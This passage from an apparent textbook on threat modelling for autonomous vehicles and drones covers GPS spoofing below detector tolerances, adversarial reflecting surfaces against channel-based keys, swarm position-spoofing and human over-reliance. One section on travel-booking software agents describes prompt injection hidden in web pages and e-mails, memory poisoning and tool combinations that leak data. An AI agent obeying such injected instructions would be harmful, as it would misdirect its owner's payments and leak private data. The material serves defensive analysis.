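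The obvious way to check a GPS position is to calculate it another way. TAS-S researchers built a system that estimates a vehicle's movement from cameras, a laser scanner and motion sensors, then compares the result with GPS. If the two disagree, the vehicle navigates by the system's estimate instead of GPS. The researchers developed and tested the system on recordings from a car, so the results don't show how well it would work on a small drone in gusty wind.

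Any such comparison needs a tolerance, because measurements differ a little even without an attack. Yao and colleagues report that most defences for single drones ignore shifts of up to about 10 metres because they can't distinguish them from ordinary GPS error. Suppose the delivery company adopts a 10-metre tolerance and one of its routes passes 8 metres from the school. A false signal that shifts the drone by 9 metres would raise no alarm and could put it 1 metre inside the boundary. The route therefore has to stay further from the school than the largest shift the detector ignores, but different engineers may choose the two distances without consulting each other.

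### Communication and hostile reflections

The assets on the communication surface are the commands, position reports, video and model updates that travel between machines, the encryption keys that protect this traffic, and the radio channel. Attackers can jam the channel, delay messages, listen in, or steal a key and pose as its owner. TAS-S also studied attacks on keys that two radios derive from the channel between them, a less familiar threat.

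Buildings and the ground reflect a radio signal, which changes its strength and timing. At any given moment the effect is the same in both directions. A drone and its control room can therefore each measure the channel, turn the measurements into bits, correct any discrepancies and derive the same secret key without transmitting it. An eavesdropper elsewhere receives the signals by a different path and so gets different measurements. According to TAS-S, the method works only if the channel is the same both ways, keeps changing, and is unique to the two radios. These conditions often don't hold in open, static places or in the air.

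One remedy is a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel of small elements that can change how it reflects radio waves. Random changes to the panel make the channel less predictable. Wei, Li and Guo (2022), in *Adversarial Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface Against Physical Layer Key Generation*, considered an eavesdropper who controls the panel. Both radios then measure h + h_E, where h is the ordinary channel and h_E is the panel's contribution, and their keys still agree. But the eavesdropper can work out h_E, and so knows part of what they measured.

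How much the eavesdropper learns this way depends on r, the size of the panel's random variation relative to that of the ordinary channel. Suppose the radios use the simplest coding, which records a measurement above the average as 1 and one below it as 0. If noise is ignored, the formula of Wei and colleagues then gives the eavesdropper a probability of 1/2 + arctan(r)/π of getting a bit right. With no panel, r is 0 and the probability is 50%, the same as guessing. When the two variations are equal, r is 1 and the probability is 75%, which means about 96 correct bits out of 128 instead of 64. At r = 3, the probability is about 90%. If something completely blocks the ordinary path, the eavesdropper does as well as the legitimate radios.

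Existing defences mostly detect signs that this panel doesn't produce. An attacker who disrupts the channel makes the two keys disagree, which the radios can detect, but this panel leaves the keys in agreement. Engineers can also test a suspicious relay by making it transmit its own signal, but a panel that only reflects can't be tested this way. Key-making schemes usually finish by compressing the bits to remove whatever an eavesdropper might know. But the designers have to estimate how much that is, and a panel they don't know about would presumably make their estimate too low.

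The evidence comes from theory and simulation, and the threat applies only to systems that make keys this way. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method is still too slow for general commercial use. A delivery company that uses ordinary encryption should worry more about someone copying a key from its server. If it adopted channel-based keys, its threat model would need to include the assumption that no attacker controls the reflections between the drone and the control room. TAS-S has since tried making keys from the coordinated tilting and turning of drones that fly together, because an observer can't work out these movements from the drones' paths alone. The two drones' keys agreed about 90% of the time in simulations and tests with real drones.

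### Three matrices for checking the list

A list organised by boundaries shows where attackers can get in, but is less clear about when they can do so or which weakness they exploit. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues offer three matrices that help to show both, based on a review of published research. They searched five databases and found 1,041 records, including 99 duplicates. They excluded 614 of the remaining 942 based on their titles and abstracts, read the other 328 papers in full, and kept 237.

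Of the 237 papers behind the matrices, 158 are about computer vision in general and only 79 are specifically about autonomous systems. The researchers also filtered out work unrelated to vision, so a team can expect the matrices to help a lot with cameras but much less with radios, satellite receivers or maintenance laptops.

The **life-cycle–attack matrix** sorts attacks by whether they happen while engineers collect data, train the model or use it. Evasion belongs to the last stage, when the attacker can't change what the model has learned but can still influence its inputs. The attacker designs an input to make the model misclassify it, such as a patch on a roof, and can do this for as long as the machine is in use. Many products go through the three stages once, but the drone fleet goes through all of them every day because its model is updated daily. The company therefore can't stop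 defending any stage, and attackers have a new chance to poison the training every evening.

The **exposure–impact matrix** traces weaknesses in how AI models work to the damage they can cause. One row starts with the similarity between models. Because similar models make similar mistakes, an attacker can develop a deceptive input on one and use it against another, which is called a transfer attack. The consequences are exploitation across many machines and a loss of public trust. The drones in the delivery fleet use identical models, so an attacker who bought or stole one could develop a deceptive input on it at home, then use that input against the other 19.

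The **stack–threat matrix** assigns attacks to perception, planning or control, and gives the scenario, target and consequences of each. For GPS spoofing, the scenario is a falsified signal, the target is the navigation system, and the consequences are a wrong route, loss of control or an accident. The matrix puts this attack on a receiver in the planning layer because Lopez Pellicer and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve. They prefer to call it a planning attack when a car mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, because the car still detects a sign but makes the wrong plan. Wearing a shirt that hides people from the detector is a perception attack, because the car does not detect the pedestrian at all.

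They don't apply the rule consistently, since their perception layer also includes patches on road signs. The distinction is still useful if the team also records where the attack entered. An engineer deciding where to put a filter needs to know that GPS spoofing enters through the antenna, and won't learn this from the word "planning".

### When machines join a group

The team could do all of this for each of the 20 drones and still miss threats to the fleet. Each drone's guarantee depends on assumptions about its surroundings, which include the other drones. The separate guarantees add up to a guarantee for the fleet only if each drone's guarantee is at least as strong as the assumptions made about that drone in its neighbours' guarantees.

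Suppose each drone is designed to report the position its receiver calculates and to treat the positions other drones report as true. If someone feeds one drone a false satellite signal, that drone will still report the position its receiver calculates, but its neighbours will treat a false position as true.

Yao and colleagues simulated the consequences in a swarm, where drones share their positions and each one follows rules for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions and staying in formation. In their five-drone example, drone 5 is about to pass safely to the right of an obstacle. The attacker sends a false signal to drone 4 alone, which causes it to drift away. The formation rule pulls drone 5 towards drone 4 and outweighs the rule for avoiding collisions, so drone 5 hits the obstacle. The attack worked with false shifts of 5 and 10 metres, which are small enough for many single-drone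 detectors to ignore. Encrypting the drones' messages wouldn't help, because Yao and colleagues already assumed that the attacker couldn't read or change them.

They also built two tools that search for such weaknesses before a mission. The first had an average success rate of 48.8% on one widely used control algorithm and found nothing on another. The second succeeded 60.2% of the time on one algorithm and 86.5% on the other, which shows that the first tool had missed weaknesses in the algorithm where it found none. Both tools did better with larger swarms and bigger false shifts. The invented delivery drones don't fly in formation, so this attack wouldn't work on them, but it could become relevant if the company let them adjust their spacing by radio.

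Adding drones to a fleet affects confidentiality, integrity and availability differently. If all 20 drones share one key, a thief who gets it from the least protected drone can read every drone's messages. If each drone has, for illustration, an independent 1% chance of losing the key in a year, the chance that at least one loses it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. A drone that leaves the fleet still has a working key until the company changes the key on all the others. A larger fleet can improve availability, because another drone can take over a delivery, or reduce it, if every drone waits for the same server.

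Integrity is harder to ensure, because a machine with valid credentials can still sign a false report. *Zero-Knowledge Proof of Traffic* (2023) notes this problem for cars that tell one another what they can see. *CATS* (2025) proposes that each car compare incoming reports with its own sensors and vote on whether the sender is reliable, so that a central authority can bar cars that send bad data. Cars keep checking what a barred car sends, so it can regain its standing if its sensor is repaired.

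This seems sensible, but cars share what they see largely because no car can see everything. A report about a cyclist hidden behind a lorry is therefore most useful to a driver who can't check it. An attacker can also interfere with the check. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) warns of attacks that delay the verification of messages while blinding or deceiving the receiving car's sensors. A team that analysed the radio and the camera separately could easily miss that combination.

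Machines also join and leave the group while it operates. TAS-S planned to describe each machine by its time, location and movement as well as its functions, because a newcomer's location can affect whether it is safe to admit. Some newcomers will follow every rule and still cause trouble. Hamad and Steinhorst expect machines from different owners to compete even as they cooperate. For example, a car might get through a traffic jam faster by driving close enough to others to trigger their safety routines. Hamad and Steinhorst recommend that vehicles treat outside information as possibly malicious until they have checked it.

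### When the machine is a software agent

The procedure also works for a software agent, but the boundaries are less obvious. An agent that books travel for its owner, for example, consists of a language model, the owner's instructions, a memory of earlier trips, and tools for searching the web, reading e-mail, sending messages and paying. Its input is text instead of a camera picture, and it acts through its tools instead of motors.

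The agent may receive its owner's instructions and a hotel's web page as one long text, whereas a drone's camera and command radio are separate devices. As Xu and Chen observed, the model can't reliably tell which parts of the text to obey. The life-cycle matrix of Lopez Pellicer and colleagues lists this threat as "prompt attacks", in which someone inserts instructions that change what the system does. The team should therefore draw a trust boundary around each passage according to who could have written it, even where the software stores the passages together.

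The same questions then apply. Could somebody forge an instruction from the owner, perhaps in the small print of a booking page? Could they alter the agent's memory so that it keeps paying the wrong account? Could they block a service the agent needs just before a fare expires? Could they read the owner's passport number because the agent typed it into a form? The three operational surfaces also fit the agent fairly well. The mission is the owner's goal and spending limit, control is the choice of the next step and the permissions to take it, and communication is the agent's exchanges with tools and other agents.

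Distance protects a software agent much less than it protects a drone. An attacker has to put an object where a drone will fly to deceive its camera, but the writer of a malicious web page can be anywhere and may reach thousands of agents at once. A drone also has seconds of flight in which its other sensors might notice a problem, while a payment goes through without that delay. However, software can hold a payment for an hour with little harm, and a drone can't hover for long.

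Agents also have a composition problem, since tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. An agent that can read private e-mail can leak it only if it also has a way to send information out, such as a tool that sends messages. If an agent has three tools that read private information and four that send data out, the team has 3 × 4 = 12 combinations to examine, and reviewing the seven tools one at a time would miss all of them.

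### Common gaps

Teams often begin with a catalogue of known attacks and stop when they reach the end of it. Catalogues and the matrices are useful reminders, but a catalogue for single drones wouldn't include the swarm attack that Yao and colleagues found. A team that asked what happens when a neighbouring drone's position is wrong might find it.

Another common mistake is to stop at the perception model, which gets most of the research attention. A drone can identify every object correctly and still be in danger. In an example from Sheh and colleagues, an operator tells a drone to move slowly into a strong headwind. The drone compensates automatically, so it looks slow from the ground while flying close to its mechanical limits through the air. A sudden manoeuvre could then make it lose control. This example involves no attacker, but an attacker who could send commands might exploit the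 same gap between how the flight looks and how much power the drone has left. The stack–threat matrix also includes attacks that bypass perception, such as false messages on a vehicle's internal network.

Suppliers and updates are easy to leave out of a threat model because they don't appear on a diagram of the machine in flight. *Landscape and Key Developments*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found 937 companies supplying components for 122 automated transport services. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU governments, covers supply chains as well as vehicles. It identifies 107 risks, 14 of them top risks, according to Connected Automated Driving's *NIS Cooperation Group* (2026). A small drone company can't inspect hundreds of suppliers, and Sheh and colleagues note that outside sectors such as defence, buyers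 often don't get the information they need from vendors. The company can at least record which supplier made each part and which of that supplier's claims it is taking on trust.

Designers deliberately leave the innermost layer open to updates, and attackers could use the same route. Blocking updates isn't a solution, because known weaknesses would then stay unpatched. Hamad and Steinhorst give the example of the WannaCry ransomware, which spread through a weakness that already had a patch, but many users hadn't installed it. They add that many cheap devices can't receive updates over the air at all. For each part of the drone, the company should therefore ask who can change it after delivery, how the drone checks that the change is genuine, and what happens if the supplier stops issuing updates while the part is still in use.

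## Finding threats that come through users, organisations and the public

No one can model a supervisor, a customer or a town as reliably as the drone company can diagram every radio link in its fleet. People in the two outer rings have their own plans and change their behaviour once drones start flying overhead, so a threat model that describes them as they were on the first day will soon be out of date.

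### Four roles for people

A person can have any of four roles in a threat model. An attacker intends to do harm, or to gain something at someone else's expense. An unwitting carrier passes an attack on without knowing it. A failed safeguard is someone the designers relied on to notice or stop a problem, but who didn't. A victim suffers the harm. Here are examples of each for a vehicle and for a software agent that books and pays for travel.

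| Role | Vehicle | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A depot worker changes a delivery van's route so that a friend can empty it | An employee has the firm's agent book "business trips" for relatives |
| Unwitting carrier | A mechanic plugs an infected laptop into the diagnostic socket | The owner forwards an e-mail without seeing the instructions hidden in it |
| Failed safeguard | A driver looking at a phone doesn't brake for a stopped car that the system has missed | The owner approves the fortieth payment of the month without reading it |
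| Victim | The person in the stopped car | A travelling companion whose passport number the agent sends to a fraudster |

The team asks different questions about each role. For an attacker, it asks what access the person has and what they would gain. For a carrier, it asks what the person handles and passes on, and whether they would have reason to suspect anything. It checks whether a safeguard has enough information, time and authority to act, and considers that a victim may never find out what happened. One person can have several roles. An owner who approves a fraudulent payment is both a failed safeguard and a victim, and a supervisor whose screen shows false data may pass an attack on while following every instruction correctly.

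Calling someone a failed safeguard means only that the design depended on them. It does not settle who was to blame. *Futuramas of the present* (Braun and Randell, 2020) examines the claim that driver error causes more than 90% of road crashes, one of the main arguments for self-driving cars. It describes how road safety researchers constructed this figure and how it became an accepted fact. A team that writes "human error" beside a threat will probably not ask what made the error likely.

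Two fatal crashes in 2024 show why a threat model should account for how users behave. Both involved BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch for hazards. In San Antonio, a Ford using the system hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. Eight days later, another hit stationary vehicles in Philadelphia. The journalist Shepardson reports that three people died in the two crashes and that neither Ford driver tried to brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the system.

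In the Philadelphia case, the NTSB also blamed alcohol, probable phone use, and a speed about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. But it added that Ford had poorly integrated its speed management with its partial automation, which allowed the car to go that fast. Its recommendations included better monitoring of drivers' attention, stronger federal standards and changes to BlueCruise, all of which an analyst would have missed by recording only "drunk driver" as the cause.

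Designers sometimes hardly provide for the person who acts as a safeguard. Moffat, af Wåhlberg and colleagues (2023), in *RS3*, describe a driverless shuttle in Stockholm that had six passenger seats but none for the safety driver. The shuttle stopped at every junction until the driver gave permission to continue, and it braked hard for unknown reasons. The driver was presumably standing, and so was also likely to be hurt when it braked.

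### How people adapt to machines

Behavioural adaptation is how people change what they do once a machine assists them. Some changes are useful, since people learn what the machine is good at. Safety researchers worry about changes that cancel part of the benefit, such as a driver with better brakes following the car ahead more closely. Another is over-reliance, which means leaving the machine to do something it can't do reliably.

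Improving a machine can increase the danger if people adapt by relying on it more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drones' software misses 1 hazard in 100 and the supervisor catches 90% of those misses, so 1 hazard in 1,000 gets past both. The company then halves the software's misses to 1 in 200. The supervisor now rarely sees a mistake, pays less attention and catches only 60% of the misses. As a result, 2 hazards in 1,000 get past both (0.5% × 40%), twice as many as before. The new software reduces the danger only if the supervisor still catches more than 80% of its misses.

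TAS-S researchers looked for signs of adaptation in the history of electronic stability control (ESC), which brakes individual wheels and adjusts the engine when a car skids or strays from its intended path. According to TAS-S (2024), studies estimated that ESC reduced crashes by 38 to 77%, depending on the method. The published version, *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024), gives a reduction of 38 to 75% for single-vehicle crashes, running off the road and rollovers, the types of crash that ESC should prevent most often. It covers 23 studies with 57 samples and 172 estimated effects.

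Researchers seldom know how far people drove with and without ESC, so they usually compare crashes that ESC should prevent with crashes it shouldn't affect, such as rear-end collisions. If C1 and C2 are the numbers of rollovers and rear-end crashes for cars with ESC, and C3 and C4 are those for cars without it, the odds ratio is (C1/C2)/(C3/C4). Suppose the cars with ESC have 50 rollovers and 100 rear-end crashes, while the others have 100 of each. The ratio is 0.5, which researchers report as a 50% reduction in rollovers.

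Now suppose that drivers with ESC become careless and have 125 rear-end crashes instead of 100. The ratio falls to (50/125)/(100/100) = 0.4, so the reported reduction rises to 60% even though these drivers have had 25 more crashes. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn raise the possibility that carelessness makes the technology look better in this way, and also suggest that cautious people may have been more likely to buy cars with ESC.

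The result also depends on which cars and crashes a study compares. Studies that compared the same models with and without ESC found reductions about 14 percentage points larger than those in studies that compared all kinds of cars. In a Canadian study, Chouinard and Lécuyer (2011) found a 41.1% reduction in the crashes they considered sensitive to ESC. These made up only 23.7% of crashes, so the reduction in all crashes was 9.7%.

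None of this proves that drivers adapted to ESC. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn couldn't separate adaptation from differences between buyers, and they call the evidence for these effects "very weak in these data". In a companion paper, *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* (2023), they compared US deaths from 1991 to 2021 with the reductions that earlier studies implied. Most of the relevant crash rates were falling before ESC arrived and fell more slowly afterwards. For rollovers, the effect was at best two-thirds of earlier estimates, and for single-vehicle crashes they detected none. However, thirty years of national figures also reflect other changes on the roads. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, separately found a statistically significant reduction in crashes that began with a rollover, after allowing for vehicle type and speed. ESC very likely prevents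 some rollovers, but the drone company should ask how a supplier calculated its percentage for a safety feature before copying that figure into its threat model.

Researchers have observed adaptation more directly in drivers using partial automation. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a four-week trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed, with groups of 10, 10 and 9 people. The researchers compared how often drivers looked at and handled something other than the controls, or took both hands off the wheel, with and without automation. In the last two weeks, the odds of these behaviours were higher with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. In two groups, they had risen since the first two weeks. The third group was inattentive from the start and was distracted more than 30% of the time, according to *Drivers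 quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). IIHS couldn't say whether software changes explained the differences between the groups. It also reports a study that recorded how often 14 people new to partial automation triggered a Tesla's attention warnings over a month of driving. IIHS concluded that drivers soon learn to get around such limits.

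These samples are small, and distraction isn't the same as a crash, but the kind of assistance seems to make a difference. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that, in an earlier study, drivers using only adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually. Neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown that adding lane centring brought further safety benefits like those of adaptive cruise control. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to systems that switch off when they touch the steering were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in a difficult situation than drivers whose systems allowed some manual steering. The two groups may have differed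 in other ways, but this suggests that designers can influence how drivers adapt to automation.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which the automation deliberately failed to avoid some road users. The researchers acknowledge that the test was too short to show how people adapt over days, and they warn that drivers' adaptations can combine with software updates in unforeseen ways. This would be a particular problem for the drone fleet, whose navigation model changes every day. A supervisor who has spent a month learning which landings need watching may be watching the wrong ones after an update. If the supervisor's corrections also train the model, the supervisor and the model will be adapting to each other.

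None of these studies included an attacker, so they don't show directly how people respond to attacks. TAS-S noted that little was known about how operators come to miss a security breach. Moffat and colleagues report that one field study of adaptation was delayed because the Tesla's Autopilot malfunctioned. It is reasonable to infer that a person who has stopped checking for faults will also miss attacks, but these studies didn't test this. An attacker might even cause people to stop checking by triggering harmless false alarms for a fortnight before the real attack.

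### Where trust comes from

More than 300 people completed a questionnaire about what might explain their trust in autonomous systems. TAS-S reports that only experience with automated systems and trust in regulators and manufacturers correlated significantly with that trust. Personality, age, sex, education and a tendency to see machines as human did not. Choosing supervisors by personality may therefore do little to change how much they rely on a machine.

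TAS-S also studied users of adaptive cruise control, with a survey of 209 people and a field study of 22. In the survey, use of driver assistance correlated strongly with trust in autonomous systems, but experience with other kinds of automation did not. In the field study, predictions based on people's knowledge of cruise control and their mood also failed. These are correlations, so they don't show whether using a system leads people to trust it or the reverse. They do suggest that a threat model should specify what an "experienced operator" has experience of.

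People can also trust a system because their superiors tell them to. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), in *Trust equals less death*, interviewed ten people working in defence and security. More junior people tended to trust systems completely, and one interviewee said, "I trust something because I'm told to." Pilots tended to trust a system only while they could control it themselves, and technical staff preferred to keep evaluating it. Ten interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but the drone company should consider whether a new supervisor would feel able to ground the fleet just after a manager has praised it.

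According to Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, people can distrust a system and use it too little, or trust it and rely on it too much. The company should therefore aim for trust that matches what the drones can do. An advertising campaign that doubled the supervisor's confidence without improving the drones would make the service less safe.

### Threats inside and between organisations

May-Chahal and colleagues warn that when departments don't share what they know, an organisation may fail to adapt as autonomous systems change. The drone company could have this problem even with fewer than fifty staff. Suppose its customer service team gets a dozen complaints in a week about parcels landing a few metres off target, and apologises for each. The navigation engineers see no alarms because their detector ignores shifts of less than 10 metres. The complaints may be the only sign that somebody is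 sending false satellite signals, but no engineer reads them.

Outsourcing makes it less clear who should act. TAS-S points out that private companies doing public work may have different legal duties and incentives from public bodies, and asks whether such a contractor is legally bound to serve the public. The drone company might hire a contractor to supervise its flights and pay it for each drone it watches. If each drone raises one alert an hour, a supervisor with 20 drones has three minutes for each alert. The contractor can earn twice as much from the same supervisor by assigning 40 drones, which leaves 90 seconds. The contract has then weakened a safeguard without any attack. If it doesn't specify who is liable for a missed alert, neither firm has much reason to fix this.

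An organisation's assets can also change without anyone deciding to change them. In the TAS-S workshops, National Highways staff suggested that the organisation might turn from building and maintaining roads to managing data. It would then hold more information about people's journeys, which would attract thieves and bring legal duties. Similarly, if the drone company keeps its landing pictures, after a year it will have an archive of people's gardens.

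For each threat, the team should record who would learn of it first, who has the authority to stop flights, and who would be harmed. If these are three different organisations, the team should check that the first has the second's telephone number.

### The public, regulators and people who refuse

TAS-S surveyed 429 members of National Highways' customer panel in October and November 2022. It found that 57% opposed connected and autonomous vehicles for business and commercial use, and only about one in five supported them on UK roads. Around two-thirds were concerned about autonomous machines building and repairing roads. Panel members may differ from other road users, and the survey is four years old, so the percentages are a weak guide to public opinion now. The reasons people gave are more useful for threat modelling. TAS-S calls concerns about how people use the technology and what it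 does to society "socially motivated threats". These concerns included how others might use it (28%), loss of attention (12%) and job security (9%).

Engineers would readily accept some of these worries. A worry about what other people might do with a driverless vehicle is close to an ordinary question about attackers. A worry about loss of attention matches what the NTSB later found in the BlueCruise crashes. A worry about job security is harder to classify.

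Regulators can be safeguards, but they can also fail. At its hearing on the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB criticised the lack of government rules for driver assistance, Shepardson reports. May-Chahal and colleagues doubt that industry alone can set standards that respond to society's concerns. The international standard ISO 39003, which TAS-S researcher Lisa Dorn helped to write, lists ethical matters for makers of autonomous vehicles to consider and lets them certify themselves, but it gives no guidance on what they should decide. The townspeople would learn from a similar certificate for drones that the company had thought about flying over the school, but not whether it does.

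A regulator can also stop the whole service, so the fleet's ability to keep flying depends partly on the regulator's confidence in it. Someone trying to ground all 20 drones might only need to force one down in a playground and send pictures to the local newspaper.

Bystanders can have any of the four roles. One might throw stones at a drone, while another might return a fallen drone in good faith, unaware that a thief has attached a tracking device. A neighbour might report a drone that is flying strangely, if it displays a phone number. Anyone below might be hurt. Bystanders also adapt, so children who have seen many drones stop above them may start running underneath on purpose.

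May-Chahal and colleagues argue that people must also be able to refuse the technology, and that organisations should actively support this right. A customer can refuse drone delivery by choosing a van, if the company still runs one. A resident who doesn't want drones overhead can avoid them only if the company changes its routes. The company should therefore check how its system affects people who have refused, for example whether a drone still films a garden after its owner has objected. It shouldn't list the objection as a threat to the drones.

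### What workshops and surveys add

Engineers can find some of these threats by thinking carefully about people, but they will mostly think of people like themselves. TAS-S therefore used social science methods with National Highways over about a year: three workshops, interviews with eight staff, the panel survey and four focus groups.

A survey shows which concerns are common, including ones the team didn't expect, but focus groups are better at explaining them. One participant asked, "Who's gonna want to make sure we're all safe and secure?" Another suspected that car companies would build in obsolescence so that owners had to keep paying for updates. A threat modeller could follow up on this suspicion by asking what happens to a vehicle when its owner stops paying.

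Interviews reveal how people actually do their work, and who knows what. TAS-S's *National Highways Workshop #1* describes a value-mapping exercise in which staff from different areas set out their priorities and how these were connected. Their discussion covered supply chains, data flows and the organisation's changing responsibilities. Such a map can add assets and dependencies that a diagram of one vehicle would leave out.

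The second workshop used a card game. Each player holds a hidden card with a value on it and argues for swapping it with one of three shared cards, discarding it or adding another space. The group must agree on a final three. Lancaster University's *About TAS-S* gives one result: security, accountability, and "Two-Spirit", a value inspired by indigenous protocols for artificial intelligence that rejects simple divisions such as secure and insecure. The discussion shows what people want protected, though it doesn't identify technical weaknesses such as an open port. The players were unsure whether an automated vehicle could ever be accountable, so a threat model needs to name a person who is.

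The last workshop, in June 2023, used backcasting, which starts from a future that people want and works backwards to the steps that would bring it about. TAS-S set out three visions of 2033. In one, National Highways leads public discussion of autonomous vehicles; in another, it manages road data and provides independent oversight of it; in the third, it has won public trust in autonomous construction machines. For the drone company, a desirable future might be one in which anyone can identify a drone overhead. To get there, each drone would need a visible number and the public would need a register to look it up in. Such a scheme would be open to ordinary spoofing, since a burglar could paint one of the company's numbers on another drone.

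TAS-S also draws on controversy analysis, which follows how arguments about a technology develop. This could help a team notice when a complaint about noise has become one about surveillance. The doctoral thesis *Autoinsecurity* goes further and turns its interviews with stakeholders into a story about everyday life with autonomous vehicles.

National Highways staff praised the workshops, and one said they let people think about questions that divisions between departments usually discourage. The praise is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the workshops found threats the engineers would have missed. The drone company could test whether a workshop does this with little effort, by having its engineers write their list first, then holding a workshop with a mixed group and counting the new entries that the engineers agree are worth acting on.

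### How wide should a threat model be?

May-Chahal and colleagues want threat assessment to consider law, ethics, experience, adaptation and trust, as well as inputs that can be quantified. Their best argument is that how hard a harm is to measure has no bearing on how serious it is. Before the BlueCruise crashes, nobody could have given a sound figure for how much a particular driver would come to rely on the system, but that reliance was a risk whether or not a threat model included it. A model restricted to what engineers can count will also be biased towards harms they already know about.

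There is also a democratic argument for involving the public. Whoever writes the threat model decides what deserves protection, and the people under the flight paths usually have no part in writing it. Tennant et al. (2021) note that calls to democratise innovation have been growing since the 1990s. Deville, who worked on the National Highways project, argues that organisations must bring the public into debates about autonomous systems as well as get the legal and data arrangements right.

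One argument for a narrower model is that security teams can act on only some threats. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Safety and Security in Automated Driving* discusses a white paper by a dozen car manufacturers and suppliers, and presents it as an argument for fitting cybersecurity into the industry's existing safety work, which is already a large task. A security team can authenticate a command or limit a drone's speed, but it can't do much about unemployment. If job loss is one of hundreds of entries in its threat model, it will probably go unaddressed while everyone assumes that someone is dealing with it.

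A more serious objection is to calling distrust a "threat". Threat models pair threats with countermeasures, and the obvious countermeasure to distrust is to make people less distrustful. A company that tried to do this could easily end up monitoring the residents' association. But distrust may be justified. If af Wåhlberg and Dorn are right that the benefits of some safety technology have been exaggerated, then members of the public who doubted the claims were better informed than those who believed them, and a company that treated their doubts as an attack would be rejecting useful information.

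The TAS-S sociologists don't want this, since they defend people's right to refuse. But they can't control how the word is used once it is in an engineer's spreadsheet. They seem right about where to look, though the narrower side seems right about the vocabulary.

A workable test is to require every entry to state what could happen, how the system or people's use of it would bring it about, and who would be harmed. Some change to the system or its operation must also be able to make the harm less likely or less severe. If the only remedy is to change somebody's opinion, the entry doesn't belong in the model. The test doesn't require an attacker or a numerical estimate, so over-reliance passes easily. Motive doesn't matter either. Jamming a drone is a threat whether the person responsible hates drones or wants to steal the parcel, but hatred of drones is not a threat by itself.

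Applied to the invented fleet, the test gives these results.

| Proposed entry | In the threat model? |
|---|---|
| Residents distrust the company | No, but the company should find out why |
| After many false landing warnings, a customer ignores a real one and a drone hits them | Yes |
| Campaigners ask the council to ban the flights | No, this is ordinary politics |
| Someone jams the satellite receivers | Yes, whatever their reason |
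| Drones replace the company's van drivers | No, managers should discuss it with the drivers |
| The company dismisses the only mechanic who can recognise a counterfeit part | Yes |
| A drone films the garden of someone who has objected | Yes, with the company as the source of the harm |

Entries that fail the test still need an answer, or the test becomes a way of ignoring people. The company can keep them in a separate list of public concerns, with a manager responsible for answering each one. Somebody from outside the engineering team should help apply the test, because an engineer may see only an opinion where a resident is describing an event. For example, "I don't trust those things near the school" sounds like general distrust, but asking the speaker why may reveal that a drone crossed the playground on Tuesday.

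## Tracing a threat from one layer to another

Suppose the drone crossed the playground on Tuesday because somebody had sent its receiver a false satellite signal. The attack entered at the system layer, but any injury would have happened in the wider world. If the company sorts its threats by layer, it will have separate entries for false signals and injured children, with nothing to show how the first could lead to the second. To find that connection, the team has to trace propagation, which is the passing of an error, a false belief or an attacker's control from one layer to the next. An attack that enters at one layer and does harm at another is called a cross-layer attack.

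### What carries a threat across a boundary

Threats most often pass between layers through data. Bulusu's *SoK* (2025) reviews resilience in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical. It defines a fault as a deviation in a signal or component, an error as the resulting deviation in the machine's estimate of its state, and a failure as an error that violates a condition essential to safety or the mission. In Tuesday's case, the false signal is the fault, the wrong position is the error, and the flight over the school is the failure. Every part in between may work perfectly, with the planner choosing a sensible route from the position it receives and the motors following that route.

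Commands pass control, rather than errors, from one layer to another. In the drone fleet they mostly travel inwards, from the supervisor to the motors. A drone will obey a properly signed order to land even if the supervisor gave it because a caller falsely claimed to be from the fire brigade.

Two parts can also affect each other through a resource they share, even if they never exchange a message. For example, a controller may be provably stable at the rate its designers expected, but another program on the same processor can overrun and delay the controller so much that the proof no longer applies. An attacker could exploit this by showing the camera a scene that takes unusually long to process. The supervisor's attention is also a shared resource, so when one drone demands more of it, less is left for the other 19.

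Trust can carry a threat between layers when one component accepts input because of where it came from. An attacker with a stolen key doesn't need to cause an error, because the receiving component correctly verifies the key and then executes the attacker's commands.

Threats that cross layers through broken assumptions are the hardest to spot, because nothing has to travel between the parts. Bulusu's *SoK* uses the term "semantic interference" for conflicts between the assumptions of different subsystems. Image-recognition software, for example, may assume that objects move smoothly from one frame to the next. If a network delay breaks that assumption, the software can misjudge movement even though every image is genuine. Similarly, a drone's controller assumes a certain weight, and that assumption can be wrong if a customer declares a one-kilogram parcel but packs two kilograms.

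A data-flow diagram shows only data and commands. To find the other things that can carry a threat between layers, the team can ask what any two parts share, why one trusts the other, and what each was designed to expect from the other.

### Outward, inward and circular routes

Tuesday's threat moved outwards, from the receiver through the delivery mission to the people below. The fraudster's threat would move inwards, from the wider world through the supervisor and the radio link to the drone. Some threats move outwards and then back in. When somebody forces one drone down in the playground to get the whole fleet grounded, the attack starts with that drone, passes through the press and the regulator, and returns to the operations layer as an order affecting 20 drones.

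Threats also move in particular directions through a stack, but these differ from the directions in a ring model. Bulusu's *SoK* describes sensor disturbances that flow up into estimation and control, and timing problems in the firmware or network that flow down into the motors. A false position can move up through most of that stack while staying in the innermost ring.

Software agents are prone to circular threat routes because they reread what they have written. Xu and Chen point out that an agent may store the result of a manipulated action and later load it as part of its instructions, which starts the cycle again.

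### Building the graph

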